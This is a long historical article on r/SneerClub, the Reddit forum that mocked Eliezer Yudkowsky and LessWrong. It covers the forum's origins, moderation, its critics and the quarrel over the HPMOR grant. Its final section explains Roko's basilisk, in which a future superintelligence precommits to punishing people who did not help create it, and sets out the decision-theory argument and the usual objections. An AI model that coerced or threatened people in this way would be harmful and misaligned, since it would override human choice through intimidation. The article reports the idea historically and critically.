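# The early years of r/SneerClub, the Reddit forum that mocked LessWrong rationalists (2015–2019)

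## Where did r/SneerClub come from, and how did it get its name?

r/SneerClub was a small forum on the website Reddit whose members collected and ridiculed the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and of the online community that grew up around him. People in that community call themselves rationalists, meaning that they try to reason better, not that they follow Descartes. The forum opened in 2015 or 2016 and took its name from an insult: Yudkowsky had used "Sneer Club" for groups of people who gather online to pick on a chosen target. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Not the critic who counts*, an unfriendly notice on his blog, listed Yudkowsky among its typical targets, with the blogger Scott Alexander and the economist Robin Hanson, and added more or less anyone who wrote kindly about nerds or Silicon Valley. Most of what anyone has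 written about the forum's early years comes from its members or from the people they mocked.

### LessWrong and its dispersal

The community's first home was LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in early 2009. Around 2001 he had set up a mailing list called SL4, where he kept finding that members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. According to LessWrong's own history page, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in), failed, and went to work on AI safety alone. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he returned to teaching because he thought a culture of good reasoners would produce the researchers AI safety needed. He and Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and his posts there later became the first content on LessWrong. The site ran on Reddit-style software and drew more than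 15,000 page views a day at its peak.

That height came in 2011–13. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. A growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area took up people's time. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found enough supporters for him to go back to research. The best-known writers left for their own blogs, where they did not have to worry about whether a subject was allowed. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, dates from that year, and its readers later set up a Reddit forum, r/slatestarcodex. LessWrong reached a low point in 2016–17. An older version of the same history, the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, describes "a rise and arguably a fall" and directs readers to members on Tumblr and Twitter and to Yudkowsky's Facebook page.

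Alexander posted his own explanation on Reddit in August 2017. A machine-written abstract of his *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'* (2017) lists political disagreements, quarrels over how to practice rationality, and awkward social dynamics as further reasons. Whichever reasons mattered most, by the middle of the decade rationalists were talking on the same sites as everybody else, and people who found them absurd ran into them there.

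### The founding

Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Volunteer moderators run each one, setting its rules and writing its sidebar, a panel beside the posts that describes the forum. New subreddits often split off from old ones. In *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, Reagle (2025) had to combine data dumps of early posts with interviews of founders and moderators to draw up a family tree of the site's advice forums. The sources for r/SneerClub are more limited: some members' recollections, a wiki entry written from the rationalist side, and a joke in another forum's sidebar.

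The moderators of r/badphilosophy, an older subreddit that mocked poor philosophical arguments found online, advertised r/SneerClub with the joking line "SneerClub: producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". *Sneer Club*, a short entry in the LessWrong Wiki, quotes the line and infers from it that the founders "appear to" have been r/badphilosophy contributors, but doesn't name them.

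Members told much the same story. In a thread that probably dates from March 2018, one member told a newcomer that Yudkowsky and LessWrong had often come up a couple of years earlier in several of the subreddits that collect bad academic arguments. Not all of the material suited those forums, so somebody made a single place for it. The member compared this with a newer subreddit that had taken over posts about the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Years later, after 2019, another member gave a slightly different reason, saying that r/SneerClub was an offshoot of r/badphilosophy, which had been getting too many posts about this one group.

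None of this evidence comes from a founder, and some of the members who answered in 2018 admitted that they did not know who had started the forum or why. Still, people on both sides, who agreed on little else, gave the same account of its origin. The rival idea, that r/SneerClub grew out of Tumblr or out of RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki hostile to LessWrong, has no comparable support. That idea probably comes from the makeup of the membership. One of the 2018 members distinguished the former Slate Star Codex readers then arriving from "the RationalWiki types" who had always been sceptical of Yudkowsky, but this remark describes the forum's members and does not show who founded it.

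The subreddit's start date is less certain than its parentage. The wiki entry says it had existed "since 2016" but also quotes the sidebar line, which contains the year 2015. The earlier date seems more likely because the line comes from the parent forum, while the wiki's editors were outsiders. However, the line is a joking slogan, not a record of when the subreddit was registered. The member who said "a couple years ago" in 2018 could have meant either year. Somebody may have registered the subreddit in 2015 with few people noticing it until 2016, but none of these accounts includes a thread from 2015, 2016 or 2017, so the history of the forum's first years is based mainly on recollection.

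### The critics who came before

Tumblr and RationalWiki did supply something: a stock of criticism, a tone, and at least one well-known participant.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, by a pseudonymous former physicist called su3su2u1, was the fullest of the Tumblr critiques. It covered Yudkowsky's long fan novel, in which a scientifically trained Harry Potter applies the lessons of LessWrong to magic. su3su2u1 reviewed the novel chapter by chapter and then wrote a general verdict, which mentions the death of the novelist Terry Pratchett and so dates from March 2015 or soon after. su3su2u1 gave the novel one and a half stars out of five, praised its clever reworkings of the original plots and its brisk action scenes, and recommended looking up its scientific references because most were wrong as stated. The more serious criticism was that the hero hardly does any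 science and instead finds answers just by looking at things and thinking hard, in a story where intelligence is the only trait that counts.

One disputed example comes early in the novel, when a professor turns into a cat. Harry protests that she has broken the conservation of energy, which he says is built into quantum mechanics, so that giving it up destroys "unitarity" and allows signals that travel faster than light. su3su2u1 objected that the same professor had just levitated Harry's father, which also breaks the conservation of energy, and that Harry had taken it calmly. Harry's physics was also wrong. Energy is conserved because the laws of nature stay the same over time, a result due to the mathematician Emmy Noether. Unitarity means roughly that probabilities keep adding up to one, which can be true of a theory that doesn't conserve energy. su3su2u1 concluded more generally that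 when Yudkowsky dabbled in a field he did not know well, he gave "actual subject matter experts a headache". The regulars of r/badphilosophy regularly made the same complaint. In the review, su3su2u1 also urged readers not to donate to MIRI, arguing that in more than a decade it had published fewer peer-reviewed papers than an average physics student does in graduate school.

Criticism also came from outside Tumblr. In the summer of 2015 Chris Hallquist, a writer from the New Atheist movement, published an attack on the LessWrong community, and Alexander replied in August with *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015). Alexander noted that most of the piece was about Yudkowsky's personal beliefs. He thought this was partly fair, since Yudkowsky had founded the community and still influenced it heavily, but he did not think a founder's errors discredited everyone who came after.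 Isaac Newton looked for the secrets of the universe in the dimensions of Solomon's Temple, and nobody holds that against the theory of gravity. Rationalists could make the same argument whenever r/SneerClub treated Yudkowsky as representative of them all.

A few sceptics started RationalWiki in 2007 in answer to Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia. They aimed to refute pseudoscience and document crank ideas, and they wrote in a mocking style. The site's most visible link to r/SneerClub is David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who joined RationalWiki a year after it began and made some 30,000 edits there. The main account of his part is a long 2024 article by the blogger tracingwoodgrains, who has long read and admired Alexander, counts rationalists among his friends, and tells readers he is not "a disinterested observer". Some LessWrong readers, who were not Gerard's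 allies, complained that the article claimed more about his motives than its evidence supported. That complaint does not apply to the dated edits and comments in the article, which are the useful part here.

Gerard began as a mostly friendly critic of LessWrong. He wrote an early RationalWiki article on the site that called most of its posts very interesting but objected to the "personality cult" around Yudkowsky. In October 2010 he began posting on LessWrong, and over the next few years he left more than three thousand comments there, mostly civil ones. Yudkowsky once gave him detailed notes on RationalWiki's cold fusion article, with the advice that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen". By early 2014 Gerard found much of LessWrong repellent, and he soon stopped being a regular. He later posted on r/SneerClub, where in 2021 he discussed material he had sent to a New York Times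 reporter who was writing about Alexander. But tracingwoodgrains, who had gone through decades of Gerard's online history and was ready to blame him for a good deal, did not claim that he founded the forum. That omission is some evidence, though not proof, that he didn't.

### The name

People on LessWrong already called what RationalWiki did "sneering." In an exchange that tracingwoodgrains quotes from Gerard's years on the site, one user accused RationalWiki's writers of "ignorant sneering and mocking" in place of study. Yudkowsky developed a theory of sneering in a comment that the founders of r/SneerClub put in their sidebar. The full comment is still on the LessWrong Wiki.

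Yudkowsky described a Sneer Club as a standard internet phenomenon, a group of people who enjoy getting together to pick on "designated targets". He expected such groups to attract people high in the "Dark Triad", psychologists' label for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In his account, members keep coming back because they enjoy attacking someone in company and being congratulated for it, whether or not the target deserves it. Yudkowsky, an atheist, used an example from his own side. He said a club that forms to sneer at religious people will fill up with bullies even though, in his view, God does not exist.

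Yudkowsky gave two examples. His "best guess" was that RationalWiki began as a club for sneering at homeopathy, and that its members, pleased with their own wit, moved on to subjects such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He inferred that Dark Lord Potter, a Harry Potter fan forum, formed around contempt for fan fiction its members thought inferior. In his account, they also saw themselves as an elite with a taste for dark, gritty stories, and felt their status threatened when professional authors praised a novel by an outsider, Yudkowsky himself, that was neither dark nor gritty. He also blamed a common attitude that nerds are acceptable targets, and that anyone who talks about science or probability is pretending to be superior and should be put in their place. He thought this explained both RationalWiki's hostility to LessWrong and the forum's hostility to his novel.

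The comment is rightly hedged ("I generalize", "I expect", "I infer"). Its history of RationalWiki is inaccurate, since the wiki's first quarrel was with Conservapedia. A fan might also have disliked the novel for reasons other than envy. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was closely tied to fundraising for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, according to its entry in the fan encyclopedia Fanlore. When someone proposed to donate $10,000, Yudkowsky asked for the donor's name so he could work out how close the total was to a threshold for faster chapters, and offered to credit the donor with "my thousands of fanatic readers". Some fans compared the arrangement to a cult.

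A more serious problem with such a theory is that it can lead the person who holds it to mistake sincere criticism for jeering and dismiss it. A physicist described this mistake in a LessWrong post called *Typical Sneer Fallacy*. Some people enjoy a bad film by working out exactly what is wrong with it, while others just want to get drunk with their friends and jeer, and the two can sound alike to somebody who loved the film. The physicist's example of the fallacy was Yudkowsky, who had called su3su2u1's scientific objections "fake" in a Reddit thread until several physicists turned up to say that the one about energy was correct. According to the post, Yudkowsky eventually conceded that he might have misunderstood. In the comments, one reader thought Yudkowsky was basically right on the physics. Others defended ignoring sneerers, arguing that a person who has settled on contempt beforehand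 has no need to make good arguments, so it is reasonable to look for criticism elsewhere.

That is a fair rule for saving time, but it can't settle whether a given criticism is true. Yudkowsky concedes this with his example of atheist bullies who were right about God. His narrower claim about whom such groups attract found unexpected support in the 2018 thread. A participant who thought r/SneerClub could be useful was puzzled by how hostile the other replies were. Someone answered that any subreddit built around mocking a group will attract people who are hostile by temperament, however much the group deserves the mockery.

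The wiki's editors reproduced Yudkowsky's comment without saying when or where he wrote it, and neither has been established. He remarked that the novel was not "then" dark, so he was writing after it had become dark. His joke about putting the explanation in the voice of Professor Quirrell, the novel's villain, suggests he was writing for its readers. LessWrong users who later argued about the sidebar agreed that the comment was older than the subreddit, which would put it in 2016 at the latest. The comment does not mention r/badphilosophy. The founders took a description of other people and used it for their own forum, and people argued about whether they meant it as a joke.

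## What was the forum for, and how was it run?

The r/SneerClub sidebar carried Yudkowsky's comment in place of a description, so newcomers had to ask what the forum was for. The fullest set of answers comes from the 2018 thread, when the forum was about two and a half years old. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its creation to 28 August 2015, citing the subreddit's moderators page, where Reddit displays the date. The LessWrong Wiki's date of 2016 is therefore wrong.

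### What members wanted from it

The person who asked in 2018 had come across Slate Star Codex a few months earlier and thought its readers were a strange little community, then found a second community devoted to criticising them. Some regulars were rude. One replied "lol read posts", and another called a follow-up archetypally pretentious. Those who answered seriously did not all want the same thing from the forum.

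One regular said the forum existed for mocking or griping about rationalists, and divided its members into idealists and cynics. By this account, the idealists tried to have decent conversations because they believed the movement could be repaired or improved upon. The cynics, including the regular, were there for "a meritocracy of wit". Someone, apparently the member the regular had named as an example of an idealist, replied that they accepted "improved upon" but not "repaired".

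Reddit already had many forums for mocking particular groups. In the 2024 article *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains lists r/SneerClub among the subreddits David Gerard frequented, alongside others that made fun of cryptocurrency, libertarians and anti-woke gamers. Regulars of r/SneerClub resisted any grander description. In November 2021, after a podcast interviewed one of them about rationalism, a listener wrote that the forum had never been "a serious place". The interviewee didn't want to make it one, but said that "a shocking amount of dirt" on rationalists happened to turn up there.

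Other members treated the forum as a refuge. In the 2018 thread, a former Slate Star Codex reader still thought that rationalists had good aims and that it was clarifying to think in degrees of confidence instead of plain true and false, but found Slate Star Codex "shockingly bad" at doing it. The member said that too many of its essays took some premise as obvious and then reasoned from it, carefully and with decent sources, to a reactionary conclusion, when the premise might be false, or true only if the reader ignored some wider context. As a progressive, the member had first noticed this when the premise was that some races are smarter than others, and had then started to see it everywhere. The member cited no particular essay, so the criticism is hard to check. It concerned the blog's method, and the member hoped to learn from it how to avoid the same mistakes.

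Specialists had a different grievance. A former psychology student had discovered LessWrong through some computer scientists and enjoyed it at first because it covered the same research on biases and decision-making as the student's courses. The student became annoyed when Yudkowsky seemed to be taking concepts from cognitive psychology, watering them down, and renaming them as if he had discovered them. After studying some history and social science, the student found LessWrong's treatment of those subjects facile too. Another member guessed from the comments that quite a few experts used the forum, which fits its origin in r/badphilosophy.

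Someone also suggested that the forum would be most useful if it discussed why the rationalist project had gone wrong and how to do it differently. A hostile visitor thought all of this was a cover for whining that rationalists would not accept the members' preferred ideology uncritically.

### Politics

A newcomer had noticed that the forum leaned left and seemed to have a high concentration of Marxists, an impression based partly on the podcasts members had recommended. Several regulars were annoyed by this. A self-described Marxist thought they were being silly, and said that Marxists were "hardly the majority" but were more common there than in the general population. Another member said the Marxists looked more numerous than they were because they were "incredibly verbose and prolific".

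Nobody had surveyed the membership, so accounts of it are impressions. Members agreed mostly on what they opposed. One regular, who divided the forum into idealists and cynics, said its only shared ideology was "Not a g-damn Nazi". Another member said that rationalist discussion ran "from Nazi to Nazi-curious". This was hyperbole, but it led to a reasonable point about who joins such a forum. If racism is the most common reason people leave rationalist discussions, those who leave angry enough to complain will mostly be people who object to racism. Evangelical Christians and Republicans who disliked Donald Trump also fitted in badly among rationalists, but they had less reason to end up on r/SneerClub.

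The Marxist gave a similar explanation for the forum's Marxists, saying that rationalists were hostile to Marxism in a way they were not to other ideologies. A Marxist who argued with them online was therefore likely to have a bad time, look up who they were, and find a place to complain about them. Class also mattered to at least one member, a graduate student from a working-class European family, who found the rationalist community's libertarian, Silicon Valley bent alienating. These accounts suggest that the forum's politics came less from any programme than from the kinds of people rationalists had put off.

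### Rules and moderation

Few rules survive from 2015–2019, and most of the evidence about how moderators ran the forum is later. A thread from 2021 or later suggests that they kept the sidebar obscure on purpose. Someone who had found the forum while looking up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with charity, proposed a short description to spare everyone questions like theirs. A member answered that this would be "no fun", since working out how the sidebar applied was a sort of rite of passage. Another said that the people responsible for it liked it as it was. By then a pinned post linked to older threads for newcomers.

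Members discouraged debate, at least by habit. In the same later thread, a regular said the forum was "not designed to accommodate" sustained argument, though it sometimes happened. Most members were not keen to spend an evening refuting a claim they thought obviously foolish when the person making it should have known better.

The best-known statement of this attitude comes from the forum's successor. After the Reddit protests of 2023, members opened a new SneerClub on awful.systems, an independent site that also keeps an archive of old r/SneerClub threads. The panel beside a discussion there, *Some light sneerclub content in these dark times*, has the line "This is sneer club, not debate club", with an exception for amusing debate. It also warns members not to debate "race scientists", whom the moderators ban. These rules are not good evidence of how the subreddit was run. The line is missing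 from the LessWrong Wiki's account of the Reddit sidebar and from the 2018 thread, and the passage on bans calls race scientists "unsuitable for the server", which fits awful.systems but not a subreddit. Someone may have used the slogan earlier, but there is no evidence of it on Reddit before 2020.

r/SneerClub had a rule about links, according to the new forum's 2024 announcement that it was dropping the same rule. The announcement described the rule as confusing on both forums. Members of the new forum could now link to "sneers and sneerables" as they liked, so the old rule presumably restricted links in some way. Its exact wording and starting date are unknown.

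The only evidence that moderators removed comments in these years is an accusation. In February 2019 an anonymous commenter on Aaronson's blog post *De-sneering my life* alleged that they deleted comments from people who argued back. The commenter disliked the forum and gave no examples. The moderators did not always delete hostile comments, since the hostile visitor's remark about whining is still in the 2018 thread.

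### Aaronson's objection

The main objection to r/SneerClub was that its members were bullies posing as critics. Aaronson made this objection in November 2017, after following a link from Alexander. He compared the forum to a blog called "Stop Timothy Gowers! !!!". The blog's author attacked Gowers, a celebrated mathematician, for preferring concrete problems to grand theories, but rarely explained any of the mathematics he himself liked.

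According to Aaronson, people on r/SneerClub usually took a sentence out of context and interpreted it so that a nerd looked like a right-wing villain. In a story by Yudkowsky, one character remarks that another seems to have no reason to be in the story. Aaronson said the forum treated this as proof that Yudkowsky was a fascist who saw no reason for people unlike himself to exist. He also said its members suspected rationalists who argued against neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic movement that began on blogs) of being neoreactionaries themselves, because they talked to them at all. These are Aaronson's paraphrases, with some exaggeration for effect, and he quoted nobody from the forum.

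Aaronson also thought that a target could do nothing right. If he wrote that it was a nice day, he joked, someone would accuse him of erasing people who couldn't go outside. He had noticed something similar on RoastMe, a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves and invite insults. After seeing enough posts, he realised that nobody was too attractive or interesting to insult, and the insults lost much of their force. If members would have sneered at anything he wrote, he could learn very little about his writing from their sneers.

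The lack of curiosity disappointed him most. He had expected somebody to eventually grant that Yudkowsky was talking nonsense about AI and then ask what was true, such as whether there could be minds vastly cleverer than ours and, if not, what principle ruled them out. He wrote that this "never happens".

Eli Schiff, who had written an essay in defence of critics, answered in the comments. He thought harsh criticism was central to the pursuit of knowledge and didn't have to be constructive or useful to its target. He also thought sneering had a place for the same reason that satire did, and added that Aaronson's post could count as a sneer. Schiff had never heard of the forum before, did not find it funny, and mostly disagreed with its members.

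Aaronson replied that he had no quarrel with harsh criticism of ideas, particularly when the critic went on to build something better, but that sneering was by definition almost the opposite. He had hoped for some good jokes about himself but found almost nothing that made him laugh. He also suggested that substantial critics were scarce because a field's more thoughtful members want to talk to anyone who criticises it seriously, and the critic soon becomes a member with unusual opinions, as he had with the rationalists. If he was right, a forum of outsiders would keep losing the people who could have improved it.

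Schiff was right that critics don't have to offer their targets anything constructive, but that doesn't excuse misquoting them, and inaccurate satire is useless. A LessWrong reader made this point in a comment on *Typical Sneer Fallacy*, saying that snark and ridicule were fine as long as they were accurate, because careless mockery gives people reason to think the mocker is after something other than the truth.

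### Testing the charge

The 2018 thread, from a few months after Aaronson's post, is an ordinary intellectual conversation with reading recommendations, and has more substance than he would have led a reader to expect. The former psychology student argued that rationalism was a late version of the Christian belief that history is heading towards redemption. Later thinkers had changed what drives history and where it leads, which for Marx were class conflict and communism. The student credited the idea to the philosopher John Gray. Somebody objected that thinking in terms of purposes goes back to Plato and Aristotle. The student answered that purpose in Aristotle is local and doesn't give a direction to history as a whole. The objector conceded this but wondered whether the habit might be a cognitive bias that owes nothing to Christianity.

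Members even gave a fair hearing to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, though several thought it was quackery. One participant explained that very fast cooling prevents ice crystals from forming and already works for single cells. Cooling a whole brain that quickly is far beyond present technology, but chemicals that make crystals less likely could partly compensate, if anyone found a nontoxic one.

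The evidence on how the forum used quotation is mixed. One participant, trying to show that Yudkowsky was out of his depth, pasted in part of his conversation with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci about copying a mind into a computer. Pigliucci asks whether halting the original body would be murder. Yudkowsky answers that he means shutting it down under anaesthetic before the copying, and never restarting it. The participant provided context by including several turns of the conversation and a link to the transcript, but the only criticism was "Olympic level gymnastics". That did not explain what was wrong with Yudkowsky's answer to readers who did not already find it evasive.

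The thread also supports a narrower form of Aaronson's complaint about AI. When the newcomer asked how rationalism was connected to belief in a coming superintelligence, the answers were about Silicon Valley and Christianity. Members explained why people hold the belief but didn't discuss whether it is true, just as Aaronson had said. One thread can't show that they "never" discussed it, and members did argue about AI risk in later years. This thread is also unusual because a sincere question from an outsider prompted it, so an ordinary week of posts from 2017 would be a better test.

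### Why he stopped reading

Aaronson kept reading r/SneerClub for more than a year. He quit around January 2019 and announced it a little over a month later in *De-sneering my life*. He had been spending hours a week on the forum and lying awake wondering why "two thousand Redditors" hated him. Part of him, which he traced to childhood bullies, was always looking for proof that society hated nerds, and he always found it on r/SneerClub. Members noticed this and made fun of it. He compared them to a mugger who lectures his victim about having an exaggerated fear of muggers.

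Aaronson wrote that members had begged him to stop reading the forum. He was going to them, which complicates the picture of a gang pursuing a victim. The mockery was still unkind, and in a thread from 2021 or later a regular conceded that he had suffered "some sneerclub harassment", while calling him an aggressor too. Aaronson also wrote that members had adopted "nastiness and bad faith" as explicit principles. A commenter pointed out that he gave no evidence of bad faith. Taken literally, the sidebar would support his claim about nastiness, but it contains nothing about arguing dishonestly. Other commenters told him that they had turned to r/SneerClub after becoming discouraged by the discussions among Alexander's readers.

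More serious accusations are harder to verify. A participant in *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022*, a discussion on The Motte, the site that grew out of the Culture War thread, claimed that r/SneerClub members sometimes encouraged one another to raid other forums and expose people's identities ("brigading, doxxing"). The participant named no case, doubted that r/SneerClub did much damage, and compared its members to ex-Christians and ex-Muslims who spend their time criticising the religion they left. Members of r/SneerClub also complained of brigading by rationalists, without giving details.

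### Reading the sidebar literally

The same participant in *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022* was sure that members "didn't take the name 'Sneer Club' ironically". People had already argued about this on LessWrong, some time after the New York Times published its article on Alexander in February 2021. A user had posted on both LessWrong and r/SneerClub, asking each side what it would tell the other to bridge the gap between their worldviews. A moderator removed the r/SneerClub post, but its comments stayed visible.

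Some of the replies on LessWrong were at least as contemptuous as anything in the 2018 thread. One person said that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they were throwing dung at you. Another took the sidebar as an advertisement for bullies, but thought that only some members were happy to be bullies. Others had drifted in and believed what the bullies told them, and this writer thought they were worth talking to earnestly and directly.

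A SneerClub moderator joined the discussion and called them all "obscenely delusional", saying that the sidebar quoted Yudkowsky sarcastically. Someone else stressed that Yudkowsky's comment predated the forum. On this reading, he was describing a type of person rather than accusing the forum, and people of that type liked the description and adopted it.

The moderator was better placed to know what the joke was, and groups often adopt an insult as a name without agreeing with it. Displaying Yudkowsky's theory of his own critics would also have been an obvious joke for the founders to make. But the moderator's answer concerns only the sidebar's wording. Another LessWrong user doubted that the target would see much difference between bullying and "sarcastically bullying".

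## What did it mock in Yudkowsky, LessWrong and Roko's basilisk?

Regulars of r/SneerClub called Yudkowsky "Big Yud" and seldom explained their jokes about him. But most of the jokes were based on a specific complaint, which people on LessWrong had often made themselves, more politely and sometimes years earlier.

### Renamed ideas and other people's subjects

The former psychology student who accused Yudkowsky of renaming known concepts had some support from inside Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI. In *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, Muehlhauser (2012), who ran MIRI at the time, matched the Sequences, the essays on which Yudkowsky built LessWrong, with earlier work on cognitive biases, probability and ethics. Even Yudkowsky's own decision theory shared core features with existing models. Muehlhauser expected some readers to think the essays more original than they were, because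 Yudkowsky cited few sources and liked to work out philosophy for himself.

Muehlhauser also expected readers to think LessWrong's views were more parochial than they really were. That is a problem for the forum, because if the essays largely agree with mainstream research, they can't also be mostly crankery. A critic could fairly call some essays unoriginal and others wrong, but would have to say which. The student gave no example of a renamed concept.

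Members also complained that Yudkowsky was overconfident on subjects outside his training. They cited his conversation with Pigliucci about mind copying, but his position was more coherent than their jeering suggested. He thought that if his original body went on thinking after the copying, he would have two continuations, and killing either would be murder. Stopping the original first would leave only one continuation. Pigliucci answered that this ignores how human beings perceive themselves, and that in a real sense the person would still have killed his previous self. They disagreed about what makes somebody the same person over time, which philosophers also dispute, so the exchange is poor evidence that Yudkowsky was incompetent.

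Members did not always defer to Pigliucci either. In a 2019 thread, someone linked to his blog post criticising Yudkowsky on science. Another member picked out a passage where Pigliucci says he dislikes scientific theories that need interpreting, and commented "this guy is dumb tho".

### Cryonics and the leader

Yudkowsky made cryonics easy to mock by treating it as a parental duty. *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* quotes a 2010 essay in which he wrote that anyone who can afford children can afford to sign them up, and "if you don't, you are a lousy parent". LessWrong's *Cryonics* explains that most of the information in a brain may survive for a while after the heart stops, so future technology might be able to reconstruct the person from a preserved brain.

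That "may" was the weak point, and LessWrong users knew it. One commenter there, who wanted cryonics to work, had looked for evidence that current methods preserve the strength of the connections between neurons and found none. A defender of cryonics addressed a different objection, that professional cryobiologists are sceptical. He or she replied that most of them study things like frogs and egg cells, and that the few who work on whole organs are much more favourable. This might justify an adult's gamble on a small chance, but not scolding parents who decline.

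According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, LessWrong readers probably knew so much about cryonics because Yudkowsky and Hanson both promoted it publicly. Members of r/SneerClub described this sort of influence more harshly. One wrote of "the Yudkowsky cult", and a graduate student who had met rationalists through a partner complained of cult-like behaviour and the promotion of dilettantes. A LessWrong commenter had made a similar point, saying that Yudkowsky was very bright but had "built a serious fanclub" whose approval let him brush off criticism.

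### The novel as a prize

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's distant future, announced that it had recommended a $28,000 grant for Mikhail Yagudin to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to medallists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. A member of r/SneerClub posted the announcement, probably that month, under a title beginning *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter*.

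One member joked that they had thought winners were supposed to get a reward, not a punishment, and another replied, "The losers get two copies." Someone offered to take the money and make the novel readable. Another member doubted that selecting all the text and pressing delete was worth $30,000, and someone else bid $20,000.

Members also checked some of the facts. Oliver Habryka, the fund member who recommended the grant, had called the novel the most reviewed Harry Potter story on a large fan fiction site. A member looked it up and found that another story had more reviews, 37,308 to 34,692. When somebody thought the money would pay for only two copies, another member corrected the figure to about 650. A third pointed out that effective altruism had a separate fund for global health, so nobody had tricked donors who wanted to treat diseases into paying for novels.

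The serious objection was that the money could have done more good elsewhere. One member was appalled that nearly a million dollars, the total for the whole round, had not gone to deworming or malaria programmes. Others thought the prize was condescending to teenagers who already understood mathematics better than Yudkowsky did. They also disputed that the novel teaches science, since only one or two chapters contain real experiments, a complaint su3su2u1 had already made.

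A critic on the effective altruists' own forum objected to the grant in more detail. It worked out at about $43 a copy, there were cheaper books actually about effective altruism, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. The critic saw no evidence that the novel would do more good than any of these, and thought a newcomer who read the announcement would be "utterly disenchanted" with a movement that claimed to rely on evidence.

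Habryka had given his reasons at length. Many of the best people he knew in the field had come to it through the novel, including some of that round's grant recipients and grant-makers. He thought its characters showed readers how to form a hypothesis, make a prediction and drop the hypothesis if the prediction failed. He considered Olympiad medallists very able and young enough to change their plans. He told the critic that the aim was not to recruit them, and that it would be wrong to press teenagers to join a movement. The organisers had agreed to hand out this book because some of them had read and liked it, and he doubted they would accept an advocacy book instead.

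The point about the organisers answers the critic's list of alternatives well. The evidence about the novel's effects is weaker, because Habryka was surrounded by people it had attracted and would rarely have met those it put off. Nobody had compared medallists who received the book with those who didn't.

Members of r/SneerClub most enjoyed Habryka's admission that he did not know Yagudin or have any strong endorsement of the team, which made this "the weakest link in the argument". They quoted that sentence twice but left out the next one, in which he said the team was working with two groups that had run similar projects successfully. The quotation was accurate, but the omission made him look more careless than he had been. This is a milder version of what Aaronson had accused the forum of doing.

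A private donor paid for the books instead of the fund. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, was still deciding at the time.

### How Roko's basilisk is supposed to work

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had known about it but not helped create it. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it was supposed to put a person at risk.

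The basilisk argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* uses a version in which both players get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends it even against an exact copy of oneself. But the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, treats the two choices as linked although neither causes the other, and so lets the players cooperate.

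Roko noticed that one party might also use this kind of link to threaten the other. Suppose Alice lives now and knows the exact program of Bob, an AI that somebody will build later. Bob's program rewards her if she leaves him money and punishes her if she doesn't. Alice can work this out before Bob exists, so she has a reason to pay now.

Roko then put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. It would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might have committed to punishing people who knew about threats to human survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat could influence only people who had thought about such an AI, which is why reading the post seemed dangerous. In many retellings, the AI tortures a simulated copy of the person, on the theory that a perfect copy of someone's mind would be that person.

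The usual objection to Roko's basilisk is that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't make anyone build it sooner and would only waste resources. This objection is decisive under causal decision theory, but less so under theories like Yudkowsky's, which can recommend keeping a commitment after the benefit has arrived. That is why the basilisk interested people who knew decision theory.

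Yudkowsky gave further objections to Roko's basilisk in 2014. He argued that the AI would do best to let people believe its threat and then not carry it out, and that nobody knows nearly enough about the AI's workings to rule out such a bluff. He added that people can adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail, which leaves a blackmailer nothing to gain by threatening them.

### The ban and what critics made of it

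Yudkowsky's first response had been much less calm. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he wrote under the post, and told Roko in capital letters that thinking about such blackmailers in enough detail was the only thing that could give them a motive. Roko had said someone at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky said he was banning the post to prevent more nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a reason to follow through, though he doubted anyone knew enough to give them one. He deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject on LessWrong. The ban lasted about five years.

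Some users were angry. One wanted the post restored and called the danger infinitesimal and far-fetched. Another replied that restoring it would almost certainly not be worth raising the chance of an AI disaster by even a trillionth of a percent. Someone called this silly, because nobody could assign a probability to such a thing. Members of r/SneerClub later made the same objection. The exchange is evidence against the view that LessWrong users obeyed Yudkowsky as a congregation obeys its leader.

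Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He wrote that he had never thought the original scenario was right, but was afraid that some unknown variant of it might work. He thought reading about it could do nobody any good, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was also indignant that Roko had published the idea despite thinking it might be dangerous.

This explanation fits parts of the 2010 comment, including Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko's post potentially gave superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Readers therefore had some reason to think the idea frightened him, even if he was frightened of a different version.

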